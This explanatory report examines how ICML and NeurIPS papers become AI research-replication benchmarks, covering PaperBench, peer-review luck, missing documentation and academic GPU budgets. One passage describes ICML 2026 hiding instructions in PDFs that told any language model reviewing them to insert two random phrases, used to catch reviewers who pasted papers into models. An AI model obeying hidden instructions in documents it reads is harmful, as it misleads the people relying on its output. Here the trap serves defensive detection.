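# Conference papers as a source of AI research replication tasks

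## What a replication task is and why conference papers supply them

A replication task tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published research paper. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, writing and running code on its own. Since 2024, several research groups have gathered such tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a common scoring rule. Many of the papers come from two large machine learning conferences, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). Reproducing a result takes much of the same work as the original research, such as installing software, writing code, running experiments and finding out why they fail. People therefore treat the scores as a hint of how much AI research an AI system could do by itself, including research at frontier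 AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. How reliable that hint is depends heavily on which papers the benchmarks use.

### One task from start to finish

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, turned 20 papers from ICML 2024 into replication tasks. One of those papers, *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024), studied what happens when engineers correct a single mistake in a language model by training it a little further on the right answer. The model learns the correction but then gets other questions wrong, often ones with no visible connection to the first. In the paper's opening example, a model learns the answer to a question about evaluation research and then stops recognising that two questions about losing weight quickly mean the same thing.

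Jin and Ren trained a second model, which needs less compute, to forecast which of the first model's correct answers would become wrong after a correction. In their most successful version, the forecast probability that correcting example i makes the first model forget example j is σ(hᵢ·hⱼ + bⱼ). The vectors hᵢ and hⱼ are learned numerical summaries of the two examples, and σ converts any number into a probability. The "frequency prior" bⱼ is the log odds that the first model forgot example j across the training cases.

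The agent starts with this paper, as a PDF and plain text, plus an addendum with clarifications from the paper's authors. In OpenAI's runs, it had 12 hours on a computer with one Nvidia A10 graphics chip. It may browse the web, but it may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication.

The agent must submit a code repository with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments from scratch. The graders copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, which makes it easier to tell computed results from ones the agent typed into a file.

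Success means satisfying a rubric, a tree of weighted requirements that the agent cannot see. For the forgetting paper, the tree ends in 921 pass-or-fail items. Of these, 872 concern whether the code looks correct, 28 whether it ran, and only 21 whether the results agree with the paper. One of the 21 requires that removing the frequency prior lower the average F1 score in every setup. F1 combines the share of forecasts that were right with the share of forgotten examples that were forecast. Jin and Ren report seven setups, across three language models and different ways of training them, and the score falls in all seven, by between 0.6 and just under 2 points out of 100.

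The agent does not need to match any published figure exactly, but it has to rebuild the whole experimental setup seven times to find out whether a 0.6-point gap has the right sign. The sign of a gap that small could plausibly flip by chance.

### Two jobs and a muddle of words

PaperBench requires *replication from the paper*, in which the agent obtains a paper's results with newly written code and never sees the original code. *Reproduction with the authors' code* means obtaining the results by running the code and data that the paper's authors released. Jin and Ren released their code, so OpenAI could have set this much easier task by giving the agent that code and asking for the same table.

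Reproducing a paper's results with the original code is easier than replicating them from the paper, but it still often goes wrong. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this kind of reproduction, lists some of the usual causes: software libraries with no version numbers, a different operating system, old libraries that will not run on new hardware, and results that vary from one run to the next. Someone replicating from the paper faces most of these problems too, and also has to work out every detail that is in the code but not in the paper.

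The literature has no settled names for the two jobs. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, calls it reproducibility when a different team gets the results with the same experimental setup, and replicability when the setup differs as well (*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research*, 2023). Before August 2020, the ACM used the two words the other way round. According to *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), it swapped them after a standards organisation asked it to match the rest of science. *Stability is Stable* (2023) dates the new version to 24 August. The European Conference on Information Retrieval still uses the older meanings. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for the 2026 meeting solicited "replicability" papers with the same setup and "reproducibility" papers with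 a different one.

Benchmark builders also use the terms differently. Starace and colleagues write of "replicating" a paper and use "reproduce" only for rerunning the agent's own script. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses "reproduce" in all cases, including for papers whose authors released no code.

Success rates can be misread when replicating a paper without its code is confused with reproducing its results using the original code and data. In 2019, Edward Raff published the results of a long effort to replicate machine learning papers without using their original code. Salunkhe and colleagues report 162 successes in 255 attempts, a much-cited figure. Siegel and colleagues include the same effort in a table of studies that had code and data available. Anyone who takes that table at face value will mistake Raff's result for the success rate on the easier task of reproducing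 results with code and data.

### How a machine learning conference works

In machine learning, conference papers have the standing that journal articles have in most other sciences. Authors submit a manuscript of roughly eight to ten pages, plus appendices, by a fixed deadline, usually anonymously. A few other researchers volunteer to review it, giving scores and written comments. The authors reply, and the reviewers may change their minds. A more senior volunteer, called an area chair, then recommends a decision to the conference's programme chairs, who make it final. Reviewers seldom run any code or experiments themselves.

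Authors present most accepted papers in a poster session, where they stand next to a printed summary and answer questions. The conference selects a small share as *spotlight* papers, which get more prominence, or *oral* papers, which get a talk. These shares change from year to year. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, describes the ICML 2026 spotlights as the top 2% of accepted papers. Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026) puts the number of accepted papers above 6,500, so 2% would be about 130.

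### What makes papers attractive as tasks

A good part of the appeal is that figure of 6,500. Writing a research task from scratch is slow, and the field already produces thousands of worked-out problems a year for its own purposes. A yearly supply of new papers also helps avoid contamination, in which a model trained on the authors' code may recall the solution instead of working it out. The simplest protection is to use papers newer than the model. Salunkhe and colleagues started from 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers and designed their benchmark so that people can rebuild it every year from new conferences.

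A paper also provides a result to check the agent's work against. One paper in RECLAIM, on a method called SharpZO for adapting image-and-text models, reports an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, and the agent succeeds if its result is within a tolerance of that number. Benchmarks made up of data science competitions, by contrast, accept any technique that raises the score. As Salunkhe and colleagues point out, they don't show whether an agent can carry out a *prescribed* method and get the number its inventors reported. The drawback of relying on a published number is that it may be wrong, in which case an agent that carries out the method correctly will fail the task.

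A conference paper's authors are also usually reachable and interested. Starace and colleagues wrote the rubric for each paper with one of its authors, who could say which results were central and what an ambiguous sentence meant. But access to authors doesn't always make a paper reproducible. Siegel and colleagues reviewed 28 papers with public code and data that volunteers had tried to reproduce in 2022. The volunteers fully reproduced 18, and fell short on 6 even after corresponding with the authors.

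Finally, the tasks are hard even for specialists. Starace and colleagues estimate that each of theirs would take a human expert at least several days. They also hired people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning to attempt some of the tasks. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts earned 41.4% of the available credit after 48 hours of work. Agents therefore have a good deal of room to improve before the test stops distinguishing between them. Easier tests reach that point sooner. For example, Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have all but solved CORE-Bench.

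Researchers also have a more ambitious motive for setting these tasks. Siegel and colleagues regard reproducing existing work as a necessary step towards agents that do new research, which often begins by rerunning an older method for comparison. Starace and colleagues offer PaperBench as a measure of AI autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out how these companies will handle dangerous capabilities. It seems reasonable to expect that an agent which cannot reproduce existing work will struggle to do new research. It is much less certain that an agent which can reproduce existing work can also do new research, because in a replication task someone else has already chosen the question and found that it has an answer.

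### Students did it first

In October 2017 Joelle Pineau of McGill University and three co-organisers invited graduate students to pick a paper submitted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, and try to reproduce its results as a final course project. McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* described the student's role as an inspector's. Students were to use the authors' code wherever it existed, and the rules called writing new code from the description "a higher bar". The organisers wanted to know which parts of a paper held up and how much computing, time and correspondence the work took, rather than a verdict of pass or fail.

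Each student started with about $50 of cloud computing credit. Under the rules, a student who could not afford to run a paper's main experiment could check only a baseline, the simpler method used as a comparison for the paper's own.

In 2019, for the third edition of the NeurIPS Reproducibility Challenge, the organisers switched from submitted papers to accepted ones. The event later became the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. NeurIPS also adopted a code submission policy in 2019 and added a reproducibility checklist to the submission process. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the policy, the checklist and the challenge as a single programme. The checklist gave authors a reason to share code and data, which today's benchmark builders rely on.

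Reproduction studies were slow to gain recognition. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a blog post on the history of the challenge, explains that such a study proposes no new architecture and beats no record, so a field that prizes novelty offers it little reward. The organisers kept increasing the incentive. Reports first appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproductions, and from 2023 in the better-known *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). In 2025 the challenge held its first in-person conference, at Princeton. For 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track, but under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* a study must first pass review at TMLR and does not enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

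The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 papers in the track, which will be presented in Sydney on 10 December 2026. Four of them re-examine just two original studies. Sixteen is few compared with the thousands of papers that the big conferences accept, so it is easy to see why people would like agents to do some of the work. The track's Best Paper Award went to a study that used agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers.

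### From research to graded task

Three agent benchmarks cover most of the range between rerunning old code and writing new code. PaperBench tests replication from the paper and uses only spotlight and oral papers. Its 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, and a language model, called an LLM judge, grades the agent's work on each one separately.

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 90 papers using the authors' code. The papers span computer science, medicine and social science, so the benchmark reaches well beyond machine learning conferences. They come from CodeOcean, a website that hosts ready-to-run research code, and each supplies three tasks of increasing difficulty.

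RECLAIM, the newest, gives the agent whatever was released with each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, and sorts the papers into *release tiers*: Run (code, data and the trained model's weights), Retrain (no weights) and Reimplement (no code). For each paper, RECLAIM's builders choose in advance the single result that the agent must obtain, called the *match target*.

Research has to pass a series of *filters* to get into any of these collections. A filter is any step that removes some of the work, whether or not anyone intended it as selection. First, someone has to do the research and be willing and able to publish it. Then a conference has to accept the paper. The accepted papers are the *source population*, meaning all the papers the builders could have drawn from. The builders choose among them by their own rules, and each paper they choose must also contain a result that a judge can grade.

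The forgetting paper passed all of these steps. Its two authors worked at the University of Southern California with models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, a scale that a university group can afford. ICML accepted it as a spotlight paper. Its experiments needed no closed commercial model and fit on one machine, and one of its authors agreed to help OpenAI with the rubric. Its claim about the frequency prior rests on a table of F1 scores. A study of the same kind of forgetting in a company's unreleased flagship model would probably have dropped out at the first step, because the company would not have published it and the benchmark's builders could not have included it.

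## What peer review and page limits keep in and leave out

ICML and NeurIPS each reject about three papers for every one they accept. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions to its main track this year and 6,552 acceptances, a rate of 26.6%. One press report gives a lower submission count, 23,918, and lists 168 oral papers. ICML's fact sheet does not include a count of orals, so the figure of 168 is unconfirmed.

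NeurIPS is about as selective. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions and 5,290 acceptances, or 24.52%. Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026) counts 7,896 main-track papers at the 2026 meeting, about 50% more. The share of accepted papers that a conference highlights depends largely on its policy. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 77 orals and 683 spotlights, together about 14% of accepted papers, whereas the ICML 2026 spotlights are the top 2%. Using only spotlight papers can therefore be a mild or severe restriction, depending on the conference and year.

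Most reviewers are early in their careers or busy with papers of their own. ICML requires them to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two published papers as a main author, and gives each of them five or six submissions. Many review out of obligation, since authors must normally nominate a qualified reviewer for each submission, and ICML may reject the papers of a reviewer who neglects the job.

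### What reviewers reward

NeurIPS reviewers score a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. Quality includes whether the evidence supports the claims. Significance includes whether other people will build on the work and whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier methods. Originality covers new insights as well as new methods. A paper whose results are already well known should get the lowest overall score.

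These criteria leave some room for unglamorous work. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a careful evaluation of existing methods, or a gain in efficiency, can be as valuable as a new method. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* also invites in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods. But the organisers evidently don't expect every reviewer to follow this guidance. NeurIPS (2026) warns area chairs that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment, and that a new approach can't be expected to match the best existing results straight away.

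The preference for beating a baseline gives authors more reason to tune their own method than the one they compare it with. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that rechecked reported improvements. In one, an older type of language model beat newer ones once the researchers had set it up properly. Another tested a family of image generators and found no evidence that the newer ones consistently beat the 2014 original. A study of recommender systems found less progress than the literature reported.

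Much of the work in an AI laboratory does not clearly fit the criteria on the review form. An engineer might make a training run 3% faster, remove duplicates from a data set, or get an old codebase working on new chips. This work is useful enough that an employer would pay for it, but a reviewer would have little to write under "originality". NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, where a new data set can be the main contribution, but routine cleaning of an existing one would be hard to publish there too. This is an inference from the criteria, since work that nobody writes up is hard to count.

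### Failed experiments

NeurIPS (2026) let authors label a 2026 submission as a "Negative Results" paper. The bar is deliberately high. Reviewers should look for a result that contradicts a popular belief and an analysis of why the result holds, so an experiment that simply didn't work doesn't qualify.

One of the organisers' model papers is a 2016 study by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that the standard explanations of why older models generalise to new data could not account for deep learning. Very few failures are that interesting. Typically someone tries an idea, sees no improvement, isn't sure why, and moves on.

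It is hard to say how many such failures go unpublished. In medicine, researchers can compare a register of planned trials with the trials that were later published. Machine learning has no general register of this kind, and direct measurements of its publication bias are lacking. The review of reproducibility in natural language processing mentioned earlier offers indirect evidence. As Gundersen and colleagues summarise it, repeating an experiment under the same conditions gives a worse result than the published one more often than a better one. If the differences were due to chance alone, better and worse results should be about equally common. Authors who publish their luckier runs would produce this pattern, but so would replicators who are less practised with the method, so the evidence is only suggestive.

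Papers that correct other papers are also hard to get accepted. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine learning conferences need a track for refutations and critiques. In one of their examples, the inventors of a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training) reported an improvement over a widely used one, but they had tuned the older optimiser badly. The researcher who noticed this said publicly that the field wouldn't value a paper about it, and posted the finding only on Twitter.

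Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. They also have a stake, since they wrote some of the critiques they discuss. Still, their basic complaint fits the small size of NeurIPS's reproducibility track.

A replication benchmark built from conference papers therefore consists of tasks in which the main idea nearly always worked. An agent can assume that a paper's method beats its baselines and usually be right without running anything. Some failures do appear in successful papers, as weaker variants of the method or as ablations, which remove one component to see how much it mattered. The forgetting paper's test without the frequency prior is an ablation. But researchers constantly have to decide whether a disappointing result means a bug in the code or a bad idea, and an agent working from a successful paper never does,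 because it knows from the start that the idea is supposed to work.

### How much of acceptance is luck

NeurIPS has twice tested its review decisions by having two independent committees judge the same papers. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, did this with about a tenth of the submissions, and the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 new chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203, or 23%.

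These figures overstate how consistent the committees were, because both rejected most of the papers and it is easy to agree on a weak submission. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, so a second committee would replace about half the programme. Reviewers do tell papers apart, since random selection would produce more disagreement. Two committees that each accepted a random 23% of papers would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 35%, of all papers, and each would reject 77% of the other's choices.

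Spotlight selections were no more reliable. In 2021, each committee chose around two dozen of the shared papers as spotlights, and the other committee rejected more than half of those papers outright.

PaperBench uses only spotlight and oral papers, but luck affects ratings so much that these papers are probably more like ordinary accepted papers than their label suggests. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to generalise from them, but it also means that the label guarantees less quality than one might hope. Even prizes don't guarantee quality. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper that claimed a way of condensing training data protects privacy. Critics then showed that the method did no better than a naive baseline.

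Machine learning results vary from run to run, so a paper whose numbers came out well by luck will look stronger to reviewers than an equally good paper with average luck. Other things being equal, the top-rated papers should therefore overstate their gains a little more than the rest. If a benchmark uses these papers, an agent that carries out a paper's method perfectly will tend to get a slightly less impressive number than the paper reports, and may fail if the benchmark demands a close match.

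The two experiments also can't detect a bias that all reviewers share. If no reviewer wants to accept a paper about a failed idea, both committees reject it, and the table counts this as agreement. Luck makes the selection of papers more random in some respects, but it doesn't bring back the kinds of work that every committee rejects.

Unreliable review scores may also make later reviews less reliable. ICML's organisers worry that such scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky, which leaves reviewers even less time for each paper. For 2026, the organisers asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers, so that the chairs could look more closely at reviews that disagreed with those rankings.

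### Eight or nine pages

The main text of a NeurIPS 2026 submission may run to nine pages, including figures and tables, and ICML allows eight. Both give authors one extra page after acceptance, and neither counts references or appendices toward the limit. ICML sets no page limit on appendices.

So authors have room for every detail, but neither conference requires reviewers to look at the appendices, and ICML warns authors to put anything critical to the evaluation in the main body. Authors naturally fill those eight or nine pages with whatever is most likely to get the paper accepted. Leaving a learning rate out of an appendix is unlikely to hurt the paper's chances of acceptance.

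ICML and NeurIPS encourage authors to submit code but don't require it. ICML considers whether code is available when deciding which papers to accept. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and related matters, but reminds reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

Gundersen and colleagues found out what goes missing by trying to reproduce some papers. They chose 30 of the most cited empirical AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They didn't contact the authors, on the grounds that the documentation ought to be enough. These were some of the problems they ran into:

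| Problem | Times encountered |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous description of how the authors implemented the method or experiment | 12 |
| Ambiguous description of the experiment | 7 |
| Missing settings for the experiment or the model | 6 |
| Data set online differs from the one in the paper | 5 |
| Code for the method, but none for the experiments | 5 |
| Preprocessed data not shared | 4 |
| No account of how the authors split the data for training and testing | 4 |

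Problems with data hurt replication attempts the most. If the paper was vague about which data the authors used or how they split it, the attempt usually failed. Messy or poorly documented code mattered surprisingly little, as long as some code was available. With only 22 papers, these patterns could easily be due to chance, but they make sense. A replicator can read bad code to see what it does, but may have no way to work out which 10,000 images the authors left out.

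Papers also leave out failed runs, because authors are rarely expected to report them. Readers see the settings that worked but seldom learn how many others the authors tried first. Gundersen and colleagues cite a related complaint from image recognition research, that papers often don't make clear whether an experiment explored an idea or tested one the authors had fixed in advance.

### Raff's 255 papers

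Edward Raff's replication effort is the best-known attempt to find out which papers a reader can replicate from the text alone. Over about eight years, Raff tried to write machine learning algorithms from scratch, many of them for a software library called JSAT. He excluded from his analysis any paper where he had looked at the authors' code or knew the authors personally. He replicated 63.5% of the remaining 255 papers, then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with success.

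Raff's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, in The Gradient, reports that papers were easier to replicate when they stated their hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training starts, such as how much each update changes the model. Readable papers and papers with fewer equations per page were also easier to replicate. Reviewers, however, had more than once asked Raff to put more mathematics into his own papers. Papers with detailed pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm in something close to programming language, were no easier to replicate than papers with none.

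Raff emailed 50 authors with questions. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The most likely explanation is that the authors knew something essential that their papers left out. Authors who answer email may also write more careful papers, but that is unlikely to explain a difference between 85% and 4%. PaperBench's addenda give agents some of the missing information in advance.

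Raff cautions that his results may not generalize, because he made all the attempts himself and chose papers that interested him. He failed with every paper he tried on Bayesian methods or fairness, and attributes this to his own background rather than to those fields. For the same reason, he thinks 63.5% (which he gives as 62%) is probably too low for the literature as a whole. It might also be too high, since someone building a software library is likely to pick methods that look usable.

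### Do appendices and code make up for it?

A conference organiser could reasonably reply that this matters little now, because appendices are unlimited and most authors release their code, so readers can easily find details that the main text leaves out.

Gundersen and colleagues reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. They ran the released code, and it helped them a great deal. Raff found that released code was at best a weak sign that a paper would replicate. The two results are compatible because Raff refused to look at the code. He was testing whether authors who share code also write more complete papers, and apparently they hardly do.

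For benchmarks, the organiser's reply is partly right. Released code makes up for a paper that leaves out details when the agent is allowed to use that code, as in CORE-Bench. In PaperBench the agent may not use it, so the text needs to be complete. Carefully written appendices help with that.

The comparison between six out of seven and five out of 15 also calls for some caution. "At least in part" could mean very little. One paper counted as a partial success even though the team completed only about eight of its 68 experiments and got a consistent result in roughly one. Lack of time also caused trouble in more than half of the 22 attempts. With 400 hours per paper instead of 40, the data-only papers might have done considerably better.

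### Documentation in 56,800 papers

A much larger study depends on these small numbers. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at five leading AI conferences, including ICML and NeurIPS. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about each paper's documentation, such as whether the paper linked to code, used an open data set, or described the hardware.

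Over the decade, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Of the 2024 papers, 43% documented at least five of the seven items, but only 1.7% documented all seven.

From these shares Coakley and colleagues estimate that the proportion of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did not reproduce any papers to find this out. They took the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues, 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone, and applied them to every year. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had only open data, so the estimate is

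0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64.

Papers with private data count as zero here, because the earlier study has no success rate for them.

The estimate is based on seven papers in the first case and 15 in the second. Under the Wilson interval, the standard formula Coakley and colleagues use for uncertainty, six successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 97%, and five out of 15 with a rate of 15% to 58%. Using both low values in the calculation gives about 35% for 2024, and using both high values gives about 78%. This range also assumes that papers from 2024 reproduce as easily as famous papers from 2012 to 2016. Coakley and colleagues themselves call the estimate highly uncertain.

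The shares of documented papers are much more solid, but they are based only on the papers' text. A paper gets credit for open code if its text mentions a link, even if the link is broken or the repository is incomplete. The model didn't read separate supplementary files, so it missed anything documented only there. None of the seven questions is about failed runs.

Coakley and colleagues also looked for an effect of the reproducibility checklists and found almost none. Before NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, the share of its papers with open code was rising by 5.0 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by 4.9. Across all five conferences and all seven items, the trend became steeper after the change in 15 of 35 cases, as expected from chance. The clear exception is the share of NeurIPS papers that describe their hardware, which rose by 0.8 points a year before the checklist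 and 11.7 after. The supply of code available to benchmark builders therefore probably comes more from a wider change in habits than from the checklist.

Papers with at least one industry author were documented about as well as purely academic ones, but their share of the total has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, good documentation in the papers they publish is weak evidence about the research they keep to themselves.

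### When a language model writes the review

Reviewers have begun to use AI for some of their work. ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. The first banned language models entirely and applied only to reviewers who had agreed to it. The second allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers then checked for reviews written by language models. For each submission, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. If both turned up, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model and pasted in the answer. People checked every case by hand.

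The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers for which the offenders were the designated reviewers, regardless of merit. At the conference's usual acceptance rate, around 130 of those papers would have been accepted, about 2% of the programme. The rejections themselves hardly matter for anyone building a benchmark, because so few papers were lost and there is no obvious reason why they should differ much in subject or method from the rest.

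AI-assisted reviews that went undetected could matter more than those that were caught. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method is easy to evade and finds only careless offenders. ICML also allowed reviewers under the second policy to use a model. It is therefore unknown how much AI influenced the choice of the 6,552 accepted papers. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which each reviewer may use an approved model for some papers and no model for the others. This should give a better idea of AI's influence.

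NeurIPS has also warned reviewers that authors may now adjust their writing so that language models will rate it highly. If that works, conferences will gradually accept more papers that language models rate as clear and convincing. Those papers may well be easier for AI agents to replicate, so scores on new benchmarks could rise a little without any improvement in the agents, though these effects are only a guess so far.

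## What academic computing budgets keep in and leave out

Conference reviewers can choose only among studies that somebody could afford to run. University researchers write much of what ICML and NeurIPS publish, and most of them have access to only a few GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the computing in modern AI. That limit affects which questions they study.

### Four GPUs for a few days

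In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single experiment (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). They could typically get four GPUs for days at a time, though some of the better equipped could keep four for weeks or get 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. A machine with eight A100s, the previous generation of chip, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

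The survey is small, and about 60% of the respondents were doctoral students. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited them through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people annoyed about their hardware may have been more likely to answer. The data are also more than two years old, though people still rely on them. Allen and Taufer's November 2026 article, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, gives the same figures of four GPUs and 85%.

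More recent evidence, from the hardware that authors report in their papers, also points to four GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) gives a median of four GPUs for accepted papers about foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many purposes. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on natural language processing. For each paper that reported its hardware, they took the largest set of GPUs and added up the chips' peak speeds. The median for 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations per second, the combined peak speed of four A100 GPUs.

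Part of the explanation is probably how institutions configure and share their GPUs. According to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), many institutions there prefer to put four GPUs in each machine, so a researcher who asks for one machine gets four GPUs. The Australian institutions average 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three, so users have to take turns. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents sometimes waited two to three days for GPUs, and another found the waits much longer before deadlines.

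A university that owns a cluster may not open it to everyone there. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) finds that 55 of 64 universities have at least one cluster of their own. But ten of the German clusters serve only particular research groups, and twelve generally require a proposal that passes peer review.

Access to GPUs also varies very widely around these averages. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which covers both universities and companies, 15 participants had access to about 86% of the GPUs reported. Access in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey ranged from a professor at an American liberal arts college with four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer to Swiss universities that were about to share 10,000 H100s.

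Public programmes help some of those with less computing power. Allen and Taufer report that a US pilot for a national AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Still, from 2014 to 2023 the country's most research-intensive universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems.

### What fits

Training a language model usually starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the pretrained model using much less data. Between 70% and 80% of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

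The forgetting paper from PaperBench fits this pattern well, since Jin and Ren worked with language models that other people had already pretrained.

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long pretraining would take on academic hardware. They used Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and searched for the fastest software settings that left the original training recipe unchanged. These are some of their results, in days:

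| Model | 4 RTX 3090s (gaming GPUs) | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

Khandelwal and colleagues report that the one-billion-parameter model can be pretrained on four A100s in 18 days, compared with 41 days using default settings. Its creators had used 64 GPUs for three days, which is more than twice as many GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues see this as good news, since it means academics can pretrain a model of this size if they can wait that long.

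A study needs more than one training run. Suppose a group wants to compare a new pretraining method with the standard one, and to run each three times with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). Those six runs, at 18 days each, would take 108 days on four A100s. The median project in the foundation-model study took 123 days. A project of that length would leave the group about two weeks to come up with the idea, fix bugs, tune the method and write the paper. The times in the table are also extrapolated from a few training steps, so they leave out crashes and waiting in line.

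The group can use a smaller model, switch to fine-tuning or repeat fewer runs. Training each version only once saves 72 of the 108 days, and a paper can look complete without the repeats. But then nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two methods is due to the random seed.

This later causes trouble for benchmark builders. In RECLAIM, 76 of the agents' runs carried out the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say how many of these misses were the agent's fault and how many came from differences in seeds and hardware. It would be easier to tell if papers reported the spread over ten runs.

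Small budgets restrict some subjects more than others. Chen and colleagues found that papers on language modelling, code models and agents built on language models used the most computing power, while papers on syntax or sentiment analysis used less. A researcher with four GPUs can do first-rate work on syntax but will find it harder to compete on language modelling.

Many researchers seem to adapt so thoroughly to limited computing power that they stop noticing it. In the 2023 NLP survey, 57.4% of participants had been unable to run some experiments for lack of computing power, while 36.2% had no such shortage. People at small companies reported some of the fewest GPUs but the least difficulty. They may have chosen questions they could study with the hardware they had, in which case there would be no record of the experiments they never considered.

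### What drops out

Academic computing budgets most obviously leave out large pretraining runs, along with the careful comparisons that would explain why such runs succeed. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with text. People at first credited its gains to its contrastive loss, the part of the training objective that pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. It took three years for more controlled experiments to show that the loss deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues think university labs are the ideal place for such experiments, but that many avoid them because pretraining costs so much.

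Small budgets also rule out testing whether an improvement still works at a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new training methods help little or even do harm in small runs, but become more valuable as runs grow. His example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Using invented numbers, he says it might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

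An academic group working at the smaller scale would see a gain of 10%, which could easily disappear in the noise between seeds, and might reasonably give up on the idea. Another method may help small models but do nothing for large ones, and it can still become a good conference paper and then a replication task. An agent that reproduces the small-scale gain has completed the task, but its result doesn't show whether the method would be worth using in a large run.

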